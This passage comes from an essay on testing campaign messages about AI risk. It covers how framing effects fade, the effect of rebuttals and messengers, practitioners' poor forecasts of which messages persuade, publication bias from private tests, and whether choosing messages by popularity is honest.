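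The effects of different framings may also fade at different rates. People might remember a story about a job loss whenever they go to work, while an argument about extinction might not come to mind as often. A follow-up survey could test this, but it would need many more people. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group. If half the effect is left after a month, detecting it takes about 1,600 per group, and if 30% of people drop out before then, the study has to start with about 2,200 per group.

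Recruitment depends less on a lasting effect than persuasion does, if people can act at once. Someone who joins a mailing list while alarmed will hear from the campaign again after the alarm has worn off. A message whose effect fades within a day could therefore be useless for changing public opinion but still good at recruiting members.

Even a message's immediate advantage over others may not recur. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, people rated many messages about Covid-19, and researchers then tested four of them on new participants. All four made people more willing to follow health advice than no message did, but none consistently beat a standard public health message. When the researchers repeated the study about two weeks later, a message that had seemed better than the standard one showed no significant advantage. They thought the earlier result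 might have been a false positive, or that Americans might have made up their minds in the meantime.

### Opponents and messengers

Outside a survey, people also hear opposing messages. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review of experiments, found that evidence of a policy's failure reduces support about as much as evidence of its success increases it. The reviewers could not estimate the effect of several competing messages in ordinary life. This question is pressing for AI because Transformer reports that a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors has raised more than $75 million.

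A rebuttal could change which framing works best. Suppose a message about jobs raises support for a law by 8 points and one about extinction raises it by 5. If hearing that AI will create new jobs removes 6 of those points, and hearing that extinction is science fiction removes only 1, the extinction message ends up with the larger gain, 4 points compared with 2. The reverse is equally possible. A tester can find out by showing half of the people who saw each message the strongest reply opponents are likely to make.

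Who delivers the message may also matter. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, told Transformer that the movement needs ordinary people to talk to their own communities. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) lends this some support. It reports that even on divisive subjects, ordinary people's attempts at persuasion succeeded far more often than they backfired, though it does not show that ordinary people persuade better than experts.

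*Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* suggests that some ordinary people write more persuasively than others, but it is based on how persuasive readers thought the arguments were. The study of 617 American campaign adverts described earlier found at best limited evidence that any type of messenger works better in general. Features that predicted success in 2018 did not do so in 2020. A campaign should test its own messengers and retest them when circumstances change.

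### Poor forecasts and private results

Professional experience seems to be a poor substitute for message testing. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared practitioners' forecasts with the measured effects of political messages. According to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, the study covered 172 written messages. Practitioners and ordinary people both did barely better than chance, and the practitioners were no better than the public.

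Forecasters sometimes do better. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted the effects of seven messages about masks. Academics and behavioural science practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, and the predictions correlated with the results, though every group overestimated the effects. *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions* (Chu, Voelkel and colleagues, 2024) found that when experts predicted what would strengthen support for democracy, academics were better at ruling out what didn't work and practitioners were better at spotting what did. A campaign might therefore ask practitioners to suggest messages and academics to say which to drop, but it should still test the rest.

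Many organisations run tests but keep the results private. When Rethink Priorities applied for funding on Manifund, its survey team had completed more than 40 substantial projects in under two years, and over 80% of its projects were private commissions. The private work included many message tests, including the one MacAskill cited to Alexander in 2022.

Confidentiality can distort the public record even if nobody intends to mislead. Suppose 20 organisations each compare two framings that are equally effective. On average, one will find a statistically significant difference by chance. If only that organisation publishes, readers will not see the 19 null results. Nobody has shown that this happened with AI framings, but outsiders cannot rule it out. Confidentiality may also lead organisations to pay for tests that others have already run.

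Moss explained on Manifund that few tests of broad framings get funded because each organisation leaves them to the others. A charity will pay to test its own advert, but a comparison of "longtermism" with "existential risk" is somewhat useful to many organisations without being essential to any. Individual donors on the site and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, solved this for the 2024 pilots by sharing the cost.

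Another solution is to write data sharing into testing contracts. The study of 617 campaign adverts was possible because a testing company's agreements with its clients allowed it to share data with academics afterwards. The researchers received the complete archive, so no campaign could withhold its failures. Organisations that commission tests of AI messages could agree to release all results after a year, when they would be less sensitive.

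### Whether it is honest to choose messages by popularity

Some people object to message testing regardless of its accuracy. MacAskill had written about promoting several "memes" and seeing which caught on. A participant in the thread disliked the word because memes spread by being catchy rather than true, and because the word sounded like tricking people into a belief instead of giving them reasons. On Manifund, Adrian Kelly wondered if the reason nobody had funded public tests of effective altruism's messages was that focus-grouping them looked inauthentic.

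Salon (2022) was harsher, arguing that longtermism is really about fulfilling humanity's supposed potential in space, which many people would find objectionable, and that its advocates had treated how to define the word as a marketing question. It suggested that "potentialism" would have been a better name, though less catchy.

Rethink Priorities anticipated this kind of worry. It wrote that advocates should not mould their message to whatever people like or disguise what they believe. It argued that testing helps them explain their principles clearly and without needlessly putting people off. MacAskill's proposal had a similar limit, since the ideas he wanted to spread were ones advocates already believed.

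The defence is convincing when a campaigner has several sincere reasons and tests which to mention first. A doctor urging a patient to stop smoking may mention the cost of cigarettes before cancer, and few people would call that dishonest. The defence is less convincing when the campaigner does not hold the popular reason, or hides a demand the audience would reject. Someone who wants a worldwide halt to AI development should not recruit people to a campaign that appears to be only about electricity bills.

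Testing can also tempt a campaign that cares only about signatures to replace facts with pressure. In the petition experiments, conversations focused on facts about the issue won the fewest signatures of any strategy. A campaign can reduce this temptation by first deciding which claims are true and fair, then testing only messages it would be willing to defend.

Campaigners also worry that their messages will change their own goals. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a movement which takes up every popular complaint may end up dropping extinction. Sherman, who also cares most about extinction, thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach the topic. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a compromise in which the group discusses job losses and autonomous weapons both as concerns in their own right and as steps towards understanding extinction risk. Its main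 demand is still in its name, so newcomers can see what they are joining.

A campaign that leads with a more popular reason than its founders' main one could check whether its recruits feel deceived. It could tell new members what the founders care about most, then ask whether they would still have joined if they had known.
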